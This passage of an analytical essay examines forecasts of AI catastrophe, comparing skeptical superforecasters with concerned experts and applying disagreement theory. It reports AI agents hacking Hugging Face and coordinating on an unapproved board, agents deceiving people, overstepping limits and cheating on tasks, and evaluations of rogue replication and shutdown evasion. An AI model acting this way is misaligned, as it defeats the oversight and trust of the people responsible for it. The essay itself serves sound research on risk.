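Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one made no change and one corrected a typing error. One skeptic halved a forecast of 0.2% after working through Carlsmith's steps, which multiplied to about a hundredth of the original forecast. Another reported an even chance of changing their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards. This suggests the forecast was too low, because a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. The skeptic raised it tenfold, from 0.000001% to 0.00001%, and later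 to 0.0001%, a change they said had very little logic behind it.

Only a few people attributed changes in their forecasts to anything they had heard in the debate. The study also had no comparison group that followed the news for eight weeks without debating, so we can't tell how much of the change the debate caused. Some of it may be a side effect of recruitment, because people chosen for their extreme forecasts tend to give less extreme ones when asked again, even if nobody has argued with them.

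### Whether the two sides understood each other

After the tournament, some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly encountered the case for AI risk, and others that the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them. At the end of the 2023 study, every participant was asked for the three best arguments on each side, as a check for misunderstanding.

The two groups' answers largely matched. Both wrote that skeptics think extinction would require many things to go wrong, killing everyone is very hard, and the case for danger is mostly theoretical. Both also wrote that concerned people see rapid progress, an unsolved alignment problem, and incentives that make developers careless. However, the skeptics were much more likely to list as a good argument for concern that even an unlikely disaster deserves precautions if it is bad enough. The concerned participants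 rarely made that argument, presumably because most of them didn't think the disaster was unlikely.

Listing arguments is a fairly easy test, since someone can repeat an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. On one call, a concerned participant questioned a skeptic (aliases Wesley and Blake, respectively). Blake thought current safeguards looked insufficient and did not know whether people would invent better ones in time, but still put the risk at about one in a thousand. Wesley could repeat each position but couldn't see how one person could hold them all. A harder test would be to have each side predict the other's forecasts on new questions, or write a case for the other side that its members couldn't distinguish from one of their own.

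Some participants also complained that the other group had misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion, and "moderate" seems fairer. Participants had spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, so they probably knew the main arguments, but they may still have failed to grasp how the other side weighed them.

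### What the groups expected in the long run

Both groups thought powerful AI was likely this century. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI will outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Three skeptics answered "never".

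A skeptic can expect powerful AI this century and still expect humans to stay in charge for centuries more. Some skeptics thought the last few percent of tasks might be the important ones and could take very long to automate, as with self-driving cars. Others expected robots to lag far behind software, which would limit AI's power over the physical world. The median skeptic saw a 20.4% chance that people will develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Concerned participants replied that AI would not need robots because it could act through computer systems and people it bribes or blackmails. They also expected human-level AI to speed up AI research and soon produce far more capable systems.

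At one participant's suggestion, the organisers asked about a wider set of outcomes, six of which they counted as bad. Three were human extinction caused by people deliberately misusing AI, by AI that intends it, or by accident. The fourth was a fall in the population to below half its 2023 level. The last two were a drop in the median country's well-being to below 4 out of 10 (it was about 5.7 in 2020–2022), caused either by people misusing AI or by AI itself. The table shows how the gap changes as the question broadens.

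| Outcome caused by AI | Deadline | Concerned | Skeptics | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 2.32 |
| Over 60% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 32% | 1% | 31.0 | 1.67 |
| Any of the six bad outcomes | 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27.4 | 0.82 |
| Any of the six bad outcomes | 3023 | 40% | 30% | 10.0 | 0.19 |

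The gap between the two groups narrows by 2.1 units in log odds and almost disappears. Counting more kinds of harm by 2100 accounts for about 1.5 of those units, and the longer deadline accounts for the rest. But in percentage points, counting more kinds of harm widens the gap from 20 to 27, and the longer deadline then narrows it to 10.

The two groups expected the thousand-year risk to fall at different times. The concerned group's medians were 35% before 2100, 3% in the following century and 1% after that. The skeptics' medians for the same periods were 7.6%, 12% and 20%. These add up to 39% and 39.6%, so on this measure the groups are about equally worried. The 30% in the table comes from a separate question about whether none of the six outcomes would happen in a thousand years, and medians from separate questions don't have to add up.

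Part of the dispute is therefore about dates and which disasters count. A skeptic who estimates 0.12% doesn't necessarily think AI is safe. One skeptic called a 1% risk high. Another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

But some of the narrowing is just arithmetic. Suppose two people put the chance of extinction at 20% and 0.12%, and both see a separate 10% chance of some lesser harm. If we ask them for the chance that either outcome happens, they will answer 30% and 10.12%. The ratio between their answers has fallen from 167 to 3, although they disagree about extinction as much as before.

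In the survey, the median forecast for AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 was 12% in the concerned group and 0.02% among the skeptics. The skeptics gave the higher figure, 4% against 2%, for people using AI to make much of the world miserable, for example through a global surveillance state. The two groups can therefore give similar totals while fearing different things, and a government would need different policies to prevent each harm. It would also need to know how much of the risk falls in the next few decades, where the groups disagree most. The thousand-year figures are especially hard to trust because most evidence of forecasting skill covers questions that resolve within two years.

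The groups disagreed about whether AI would have a reason to kill everyone and whether it could. Blake pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes but don't try to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Concerned participants answered that AI could wipe out humans without hating them, as a side effect of using the planet's resources for something else. Skeptics also stressed how scattered people are. One mentioned Iqaluit in northern Canada, reachable only by air or sea, and another mentioned the roughly seven million people who live off the land in Papua New Guinea. Concerned participants thought that a superintelligent system could spend years removing such obstacles, perhaps by first making people less dispersed, and could invent weapons that nobody has yet imagined.

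These arguments help explain the second row of the table. The median skeptic thought AI was several times more likely to kill 60% of humanity than to cause an existential catastrophe. But the two groups still differed widely on the 60% threshold, so the difficulty of killing the last survivors explains only part of their disagreement.

### Theory, base rates and long chains

The concerned group gave higher odds than the skeptics to a very good outcome as well as to catastrophe. Its median member gave a 38% chance that people will deploy powerful AI by 2100 and that well-being in the median country will exceed 8 out of 10, with no extinction or population collapse. The median skeptic gave that outcome 13.5%, and gave 25.5% to a world with powerful AI and middling well-being, compared with the concerned group's 10%. The concerned participants expected AI to change the world enormously, for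 better or worse, while the skeptics expected a world closer to today's.

Rosenberg and colleagues connect this with beliefs that go beyond AI. The skeptics tended to start from the *base rate* of drastic change, or how often it has happened in the past. They noted that complex changes usually take a long time and confident theories about the future usually fail. Concerned participants thought that past technologies were a poor guide to something this new. When they did use history, they often cited the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of many large animals. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the skeptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI will destroy a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was that humans will go on living alongside something much smarter than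 they are.

According to a concerned participant with the alias Teshi, skeptics multiply the probabilities of everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out and get a low chance of extinction, while concerned people multiply the probabilities of everything that must go right for humanity to survive and get a low chance of survival. Three skeptics named the many events needed for extinction as their biggest disagreement with the other side. Carlsmith and Soares had built their opposing arguments in the same two ways, and both left out what would happen if one of the steps did not occur.

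Wesley and Blake reached the same problem by the end of their call. The moderator suggested that Blake was reserving most of the probability for the many possibilities nobody had thought of, and Wesley asked why humans would end up fine in 99% of them. In terms of the argument-failure formula, they disagreed about the fallback, the risk that remains if the specific story of AI catastrophe is wrong. Blake thought it was low because the world is complicated and people adapt. Wesley wasn't reassured by the world's complexity, since he thought most random rearrangements of the world would leave no humans alive. That comparison is a stretch, because people will be steering events. But Blake didn't explain why the unforeseen possibilities should be so safe, beyond a general expectation that people will adapt.

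The groups also trusted different people. Each would take notice if its own peers changed their minds about AI risk by 2030, but would mostly take less notice if the other side's experts did. That makes it hard for a debate to change anyone's views, because much of what people learn in a debate is what their opponents think.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of public arguments about AI, also concludes that disputes about AI risk are mainly about causes, forecasts and what intelligence and control are, rather than morals. That fits the skeptics' remarks about a 1% risk being too high. But the evidence for a clash of worldviews is weaker than the evidence about forecasts. It comes mostly from the organisers' reading of forum posts, calls and survey comments, and they didn't check whether the same people show similar trust or distrust of theory in debates unrelated to AI. So "worldview"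 may partly be a label for disagreement that the other explanations didn't cover.

Facts can still change people's broad starting assumptions. One concerned participant had based a forecast partly on how often *Homo sapiens* drove other human species to extinction. They lowered the forecast from 22.9% to 17.5% after finding evidence that the record was less bleak than they had thought.

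## What events up to late 2026 have done to the questions set for 2030

Participants in the 2023 study estimated how likely various events were to happen by 2030, and how high they would put the risk of existential catastrophe if a particular event happened. They spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others. By December 2026, events had settled some of these questions and partly settled others.

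### Copying itself and staying switched on

The question that promised to bring the two groups closest together involves METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was called ARC Evals in 2023. It asks whether METR, or a project with similar goals, will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models have three abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues define them roughly as follows:

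- *Replication*: models can make detailed, workable plans for copying themselves without direct human help.
- *Resources*: they can independently obtain whatever they need to run and to copy themselves.
- *Evading shutdown*: they can resist attempts to turn them off when they are running outside a controlled environment.

The evidence must come from real-world conditions or from tests that closely imitate them. No model has to have escaped or done any harm.

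The median skeptic put the chance of a yes at 1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. After a yes, the median skeptic's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%, while the median concerned participant's would stay at 25%. After a no, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 22.8%, and the median skeptic's would stay at 0.1%. In percentage points, the gap would narrow more after a no (from 24.9 to 22.7) than after a yes (to 24). In base-10 log odds, it would narrow far more after a yes (from 2.52 to 1.52) than after a no (to 2.47).

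These answers are rough. In a ten-minute version of nearly the same question, the concerned group's median chance of a yes was 40% rather than 25%, and the median skeptic's estimate would have moved only to 0.25%.

### What the evaluators have found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models on simplified versions of the tasks involved in replication. On 11 such tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded over 60% of the time. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the models were better at early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them. The institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed in the real world. The tests cover parts of the job separately, so UK AISI treats failure as evidence that a model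 can't replicate, but doesn't treat success as proof that it can.

METR reached a similar view in November 2025, after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR uses the term *rogue replication* for an AI system's ability to acquire and maintain the resources it needs to operate independently of humans, and to stop people from shutting it down. That is close to the wording of the 2030 question. METR thought agents developed over the next six months were unlikely to be capable of rogue replication if progress stayed on trend, partly because agents do worse in messy real settings than in tests. Some that could solve hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

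METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small *rogue deployment*, meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change quickly and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

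On these findings, the 2030 question has not yet resolved as a yes. Planning is probably the ability closest to meeting the question's standard, since an agent that could start a rogue deployment could presumably plan one. However, running secretly on a developer's own computers is easier than setting up a copy elsewhere. Models have some ability to gather resources, at least in simplified tests. The evidence is weakest for evading shutdown. In October 2026 METR still attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to their limited capabilities. The question also requires an evaluator to establish that the abilities exist, and "plausibly" is too weak to meet that requirement.

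METR or a similar project would have to make that judgment, using its own standard of effectiveness. If several projects disagreed, a panel of experts would determine the majority view among the projects. Researchers at Open Philanthropy, or a similar group chosen by the study's organisers, would decide which projects count.

A "no" in 2030 could therefore mean that models lack the abilities, or only that no evaluator could show that they have them. METR relies on companies for access to their internal models. In the 2026 exercise it let any company withdraw silently and redact information about itself, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also warns that the abilities AI systems need to speed up AI research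 are getting harder to measure.

### Break-ins at real companies

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unapproved shared message board. Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed in 2026 that their models had entered real outside systems during tests. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt at concealment.

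Unlike the simplified tests, these incidents provide evidence from the real world. An agent that can enter another company's computers has part of what it needs to gather resources. But it would also have to keep using those computers, and several days of access doesn't show that it could survive a determined attempt to switch it off.

Concerned commentators saw the Hugging Face hack as confirmation of their views. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) called it "exactly what has been predicted". Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, told a Senate subcommittee that about a thousand agents had taken part, and warned that companies that automate AI research will have swarms hundreds of times larger (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, 2026).

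But a skeptic could also have expected agents to break rules to finish a task, and still put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.1%. METR's findings from earlier in the year are consistent with that view. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios of them taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. The incidents are strong evidence that agents don't reliably stay within their limits, but much weaker evidence about whether they would try to take over.

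The political reaction is ambiguous too. Many skeptics had expected society to respond well to early signs of danger. By the end of September, a legal group had sued OpenAI over the hack, and senators had held a hearing on rogue AI. At the hearing, METR's president, Painter (2026), urged in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* that policymakers get reliable information about what AI systems have actually done. But Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would hand China the lead, and that OpenAI's chief executive declined to appear. Skeptics can cite how quickly the hearing came as support for their view, though concerned forecasters can reply that a hearing doesn't restrain anyone.

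### Five other questions

The table gives each group's median forecast from 2023 for five more questions.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, or one of the unsolved Hilbert or Millennium Prize problems | 10% | 20% | Apparently met |
| AI can reliably write bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines | 65% | 70% | Unclear; depends on "reliably" and "bug-free" |
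| A developer tries to disable or destroy its own AI system, which cost at least $10 million, after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | Arguable; depends on "disable" |
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | Not met |
| The computing power needed for a leading benchmark's top score falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% | No known case |

Of the questions set for 2030, the mathematics one has most clearly been answered yes. In November 2026 a proof made with AI appeared for the Riemann hypothesis, which is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem. For the question to resolve formally, a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers would still have to agree that AI supplied the key pieces. The skeptics had given this event twice the probability that the concerned group did, so the proof favours them by a likelihood ratio of two. That ratio is as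 large as the one from Yudkowsky's Olympiad bet with Christiano, but it favours the less worried side. Neither group had thought the event mattered much for the risk. The concerned group's median risk estimate was 20% if it happened and 23.8% if it didn't, and the skeptics' medians were 0.12% and 0.10%.

METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. It also found that agents had cheated in some of the apparently successful runs on long tasks. Completing a large project doesn't show that the code is free of bugs or that the agent could reliably do it again.

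The question about a developer disabling its own AI system counts autonomous hacking as power-seeking, so the Hugging Face agents seem to meet that half of it. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days in September 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. Someone could call that disabling a system, but the question seems to have been written with something more drastic in mind. The ruling would matter, because the concerned group's median estimate was 30% given a yes and 17.8% given a no.

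The two groups' forecasts differed most on required testing of all the questions set for 2030, but the question wasn't a crux for the median member of either group. The median forecast of catastrophe was 21% among the concerned and 0.1% among the skeptics, whether or not the government required testing. In May 2026, *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* noted that no federal framework required AI companies to accept independent assessment of the risks from their internal models. In September, Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, was still urging an investigation that could lead to regulation. The skeptics' low forecast of required testing looks better so far, although the government has four more years to act.

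### Whether the people each side trusts have changed their minds

Two of the questions are about other people's risk estimates. One asks whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament, surveyed again in 2030, will put the risk from AI at 5% or more. The skeptics gave this a 5% chance and said it would raise their median estimate to 1%. The other asks whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) will say by 2030 that their estimate has halved. The concerned group gave this a 20% chance. A yes would lower their median to 6% but would not change the median skeptic's estimate.

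Only a new survey of the tournament's superforecasters can settle the first question, so a change of mind by one famous forecaster or a different panel wouldn't count. The researchers' question has no stated starting figures, which makes a halving hard to verify. Soares gave over 77% and Nanda 9% for Carlsmith's argument, but those figures were for 2070 and for one kind of catastrophe. If we used them anyway, Soares's estimate would have to fall below about 39% and Nanda's to 4.5%. Soares has since co-written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which gives little sign that his estimate is falling.

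The 2023 answers also imply what should happen if neither set of people changes its mind. Suppose a concerned forecaster estimates the risk at 25%, sees a 20% chance that the researchers' estimates will halve, and would then drop to 6%. For today's estimate to equal the average of the two possible later ones, the forecaster must expect to rise to about 30% if the researchers don't budge:

0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 29.75% = 25%

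The same calculation for a skeptic who starts at 0.1% and sees a 5% chance of moving to 1% gives about 0.05% if the superforecasters don't change their views. The two sides should therefore move further apart if the people each side trusts don't change their views. The calculation treats medians as one person's estimates, so it gives only the direction and rough size of the change.

### Why a yes might move nobody

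Even a clear yes on the replication question could leave both sides' estimates roughly unchanged. One skeptic, under the alias James, listed reasons not to worry about a yes. The models might only barely have the three abilities. They might never use those abilities in the wild, harm anyone or be able to improve themselves. A yes would also probably make people work harder on safeguards.

Concerned participants disagreed among themselves. One would add ten percentage points to the risk, because a yes would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner. Another would be slightly less worried, because evaluators would have caught the problem by 2030. A third thought both effects were real and couldn't tell which was larger. These reactions can cancel out in a median, which may be why the concerned group's median stayed at 25%.

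A yes could also widen the disagreement between particular people. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.20% and a concerned participant who puts it at 22.9%. After a yes, their estimates would move to 0.22% and 30.5%, widening the gap by more than seven points, while a no would narrow it by about three and a half. The question was expected to bring their estimates closer mainly because both thought a no was more likely.

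As with Carlsmith's steps, people may be imagining different events when they read the same words. Suppose a question would resolve yes if a model either defied a government's efforts to turn it off or merely passed a test on a technicality. Two people both put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, and agree that it would be 5% after the defiance and still 0.1% after the technicality. If one thinks a yes has a 90% chance of being a technicality, that person's estimate after a yes is 0.6%. If the other thinks the chance is 50%, that person's estimate is 2.6%. They seem to disagree about what the evidence means, but they would respond identically to either event.

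### Writing better questions

The replication question would be more useful as three questions, because progress on two of the abilities currently doesn't show if the third is missing. "Evading shutdown" also needs levels, since copies that restart one another when someone turns one off are much less impressive than a model that breaks into guarded data centres and keeps running there. The question should also distinguish abilities that evaluators find in a test from those that come to light after a break-in, since the first can reassure people and the second rarely will. The 2023 participants estimated the risk only for a yes, and the organisers calculated the estimates for a no. Asking participants for both would show whether they had thought about what a no would mean.

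The wording of a question also affects what its answers mean. A reader of *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the Forecasting Research Institute's later expert panel, pointed out that one question asked what percentage of panel members would choose each scenario for AI progress. Someone who is 51% sure of a scenario might expect 80% of the panel to choose it, so these answers may not be probabilities of the scenarios.

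Better questions can also come from asking experts in detail what they expect to happen on the way to a catastrophe. The institute tried this in *Conditional Trees*, and eight superforecasters judged the resulting questions for 2030 to be, on average, nine times as informative about extinction risk as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. That figure comes from a small group and measures how much people expected to change their minds. The organisers of the 2023 study could already test such expectations by asking their 22 participants whether, and by how much, the Riemann proof changed their estimates.

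## Missing information or different starting points

After eight weeks of exchange, the median skeptic put the risk at 0.12% and the median concerned forecaster put it at 20%. Perhaps one group had information the other lacked, or perhaps both had much the same information but started from different priors. The distinction matters because people can share information, but evidence that both sides read the same way leaves the difference in their priors unchanged.

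### Splitting the gap

A person's current odds are their prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence they have seen. For two imaginary forecasters, Cora and Dan, dividing one set of odds by the other and taking logarithms gives:

log(Cora's odds / Dan's odds) = log(Cora's prior odds / Dan's prior odds) + log(Cora's likelihood ratio / Dan's likelihood ratio)

The gap in log odds is therefore the gap in priors plus the gap in evidence.

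Suppose Cora and Dan both start at 1%, and Cora then reads a confidential test report with a likelihood ratio of 25. Her estimate rises to about 20%, while Dan's stays at 1%. The report accounts for the whole gap, and it is *private evidence* because Dan hasn't seen it. If he reads it and agrees about the ratio, he will move to about 20% too.

Suppose that Cora starts at 20% and Dan at 0.1%, and both read a report that they agree has a ratio of 5. Cora moves to 56% and Dan to 0.5%, so the gap widens in percentage points but stays at 2.4 in base-10 log odds. Only very strong evidence would give them similar percentages. A ratio of 10,000, for example, would take Cora to 99.96% and Dan to 91%.

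Moving from the skeptics' 0.12% to the concerned group's 20% requires a likelihood ratio of about 208. That is equivalent to nearly eight independent results, each as informative as the Olympiad medal was in Yudkowsky's bet with Christiano. If missing information explained the whole gap, one group must have had evidence that strong, and the other still hadn't taken it in by the end of the project.

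### Why sharing estimates should be enough

In theory, people with the same prior don't need to show each other their evidence to agree. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior and their current estimates are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. *Common knowledge* means that both know the estimates, each knows the other knows them, each knows the other knows that, and so on without end.

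The proof starts with the set of all situations that fit what Cora and Dan commonly know, and divides it into pieces according to what Cora would privately know in each. Her estimate of catastrophe is 20% in every piece, since otherwise it wouldn't be common knowledge that she says 20%. The chance of catastrophe in the whole set is therefore also 20%. Dividing the same set by what Dan would privately know shows that the chance in the whole set also equals his estimate. Because they share a prior, they assign the whole set the same chance of catastrophe, so their estimates are the same.

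Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree, as an example adapted from Aumann shows. An AI model is one of four equally likely versions, W, X, Y and Z, of which W and Z are dangerous. Cora's test shows whether the model is in the pair W and X or the pair Y and Z. Dan's test shows only whether it is Z. The model is in fact W, so Cora puts the chance of danger at one half and Dan, who has ruled out Z, puts it at one third. Each can work out the other's figure, but their estimates still differ.

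Suppose Dan now says "one third" aloud. Cora already knew that the model wasn't Z, so she repeats "one half". If the model had been Y, she would have learned that from Dan's remark and dropped to zero. Since she doesn't, Dan can rule out Y, and he moves to one half too.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that this kind of exchange ends in agreement after a finite number of steps if each person's information distinguishes only finitely many situations. The two may repeat the same conflicting figures for any number of rounds before they suddenly agree. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they showed that almost any finite series of stated estimates, however erratic, could come from two rational people with a common prior. The exception is a series in which someone claims complete certainty and the other person doesn't immediately agree. So the groups'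 small movement in the 2023 study is some evidence, though not proof, that they had different priors, because long stalemates between people with a common prior require very special arrangements of information. In nearly all cases, the two would need only a single step to reach the estimate they would have reached by pooling their evidence.

Forecasters can also agree while holding different evidence. Suppose a disaster will happen if two tossed coins match, and Cora has seen one coin and Dan the other. Both say 50%, and exchanging only their estimates would never change them. But if they told each other what they had seen, they would know whether the disaster will happen. Two forecasters who both say 10% may likewise have a lot to learn from each other.

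An estimate also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In another of Aumann's examples, two people start out thinking that every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. The first should put the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds after seeing one head, and also after seeing three heads and a tail. If the second has seen a single tail, and so says one third, pooling their evidence gives 50% in the first case and 57% in the second.

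### Which assumptions people break

Real disagreements persist, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail in practice. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman points to several that Aumann left unstated. For example, it must be common knowledge which prior the two people share and that both update it correctly. Cora and Dan could have the same prior and still disagree if each suspects the other of reasoning badly.

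Aumann recognised this problem. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities, a view now known as the *common-prior assumption*. Aumann thought his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree. But he didn't consider this conclusive, because such people may still suspect each other of systematic errors.

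Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, reviewed later work and found that versions of the theorem still hold when most of its assumptions are weakened, but not when people have different priors. People don't have to be perfect reasoners, or certain that they have understood each other. If both see only a small chance of a misunderstanding, their disagreement should be small too.

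Cowen and Hanson also describe a useful test. If Cora and Dan share a prior and trust each other, Cora shouldn't be able to predict whether Dan's next estimate will be higher or lower than the one she just gave. In the 2023 study, every concerned participant could easily predict that the skeptics would give a lower estimate.

Cowen and Hanson suspect that much disagreement comes from people assuming, without good evidence, that they reason better than others. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors considered themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. Since people criticise this habit in others, Cowen and Hanson call typical disagreements dishonest. That seems too harsh for the dispute about AI, where superforecasters can point to a track record and AI researchers to their knowledge of the subject. But the two sides could compare evidence on which of these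 is the better guide to a catastrophe in 2100.

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, asks what people must believe about where their priors came from. Two astronomers might have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite, because their priors differ. To be consistent, each must think their own prior favours a finite universe only when a finite universe really is more likely, and that the other's prior is a worse guide. Genes and upbringing give neither astronomer a reason to believe this.

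AI forecasters can ask themselves the same question. Superforecasters and AI safety researchers learn their habits of thought in different communities, and someone who joined one for reasons unrelated to AI might have had the other's prior if they had joined it instead. Realising this should make people on both sides less attached to their starting points. But it doesn't tell them which prior to adopt, and Hanson's argument doesn't apply to someone who can show that their community produces better judgment.

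### Different readings of the same evidence

People can also start from the same prior, see the same evidence and move in opposite directions. In *Diverging Opinions*, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) produced this effect in a laboratory with 48 students. They used four equally likely urns, each with two compartments. One compartment held mostly red or mostly green balls, and the other held mostly black or mostly white ones, always in a three-to-one ratio. The students bet on whether the chosen urn was one of the red-and-black and green-and-white urns or one of the other two, so knowing the main colour in only one compartment didn't help.

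Each student privately saw one ball from the red-and-green compartment. In some sets of bets, everyone then watched 14 draws from the black-and-white compartment. If the first draw is black, a student who saw a red ball should put the chance of the first group at 62.5%, and one who saw a green ball should put it at 37.5%. As more black balls appear, these figures approach 75% and 25%. The students agree about what the public draws show, but this shared evidence makes their estimates diverge because they have different private information about the other compartment.

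At the end, Andreoni and Mylovanov showed the students the total of everyone's earlier bets, which gave them enough information to agree. They still disagreed in nine of 24 sets. The students gave their own earlier bets more than twice the weight of other people's, but did not make this mistake with evidence they saw directly. About a fifth of them had bet heavily on one group after the first ball, when they had no reason to prefer either. This suggests that forecasters should show each other their evidence, not only their estimates.

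Suppose Cora and Dan both think there is a 20% chance that an AI model has dangerous aims, and the model then passes a safety test. They agree that a safe model would certainly pass, and that a dangerous one would pass 90% of the time if it recognised the test and 10% of the time if it didn't. Cora thinks there is an 80% chance that a dangerous model would recognise the test, so she expects a dangerous model to pass 74% of the time. Dan thinks the chance is 20%, so he expects it to pass 26% of the time. After the test, Cora's estimate that the model is dangerous falls to 16%, and Dan's falls to 6%.

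Two people may have the same prior about dangerous aims but different beliefs about whether models recognise tests. Researchers can study that question, so this disagreement is easier to resolve than one about AI risk as a whole. When people interpret the same evidence differently, it is often because they have different priors or information about some narrower question.

### Measuring what remains

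Cora and Dan can use the breakdown as a procedure. They list all the relevant evidence and show each other whatever is private. Each then writes down a likelihood ratio for every item without seeing the other's answers. They go through the items in order, taking the earlier ones as given, so that overlapping evidence isn't counted twice. Dividing a person's current odds by the product of their ratios gives the prior odds they must have started from.

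This table gives Cora and Dan the final medians from the 2023 study, but the likelihood ratios are invented. It shows their answers before Dan reads Cora's unpublished result.

| Evidence | Cora | Dan | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unpublished test result that only Cora has seen | 4 | 1 | 0.60 |
| AI agents deceive people on hard tasks | 3 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| AI has not yet caused a disaster | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
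| AI has improved faster than most people forecast | 2 | 1.2 | 0.22 |
| Implied prior | 1.1% | 0.13% | 0.94 |
| Current estimate | 20% | 0.12% | 2.32 |

Private evidence makes up 26% of the gap, different readings of shared evidence 34%, and different priors 40%. If Dan reads the unpublished result and gives it a likelihood ratio of 2, his estimate doubles to 0.24%, and half of the gap from that result becomes a difference in readings. He and Cora can then discuss why her ratio is twice his.

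The implied prior is the least reliable number in the table. It is whatever the listed evidence doesn't explain, so it includes the error from every forgotten item and badly guessed ratio. A simple check is to ask for the prior directly. If Cora says hers was 5%, her own ratios imply a current estimate of 53%, so at least one of her figures must be wrong.

A prior also depends on which evidence has been listed separately. Dan's 0.13% may rest on how rarely new technologies have led to disaster. That record is also evidence, so he could add it to the table. The two could keep moving evidence from their priors to the table until they reached assumptions neither could justify, or gave up. Some evidence can't go on a shared list, such as the examples missing from the public version of METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic.

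### Whether skeptics have missed the arguments

People who have never heard an argument are also missing information. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests that unfamiliarity with the arguments accounts for some of the skepticism among AI experts. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 experts responded. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

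The survey asked how well respondents knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. The answers formed two clusters. People who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always switch off a misbehaving system. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. The "uncontrollable agent" view holds that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that researchers should worry about catastrophe. The clusters show which opinions go together, but many experts could still fall somewhere between the two views.

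Many respondents didn't know the safety concepts. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21% knew it at least fairly well. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, which is too low. People who knew these concepts were more concerned. Only 15% of those familiar with *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than people, thought we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

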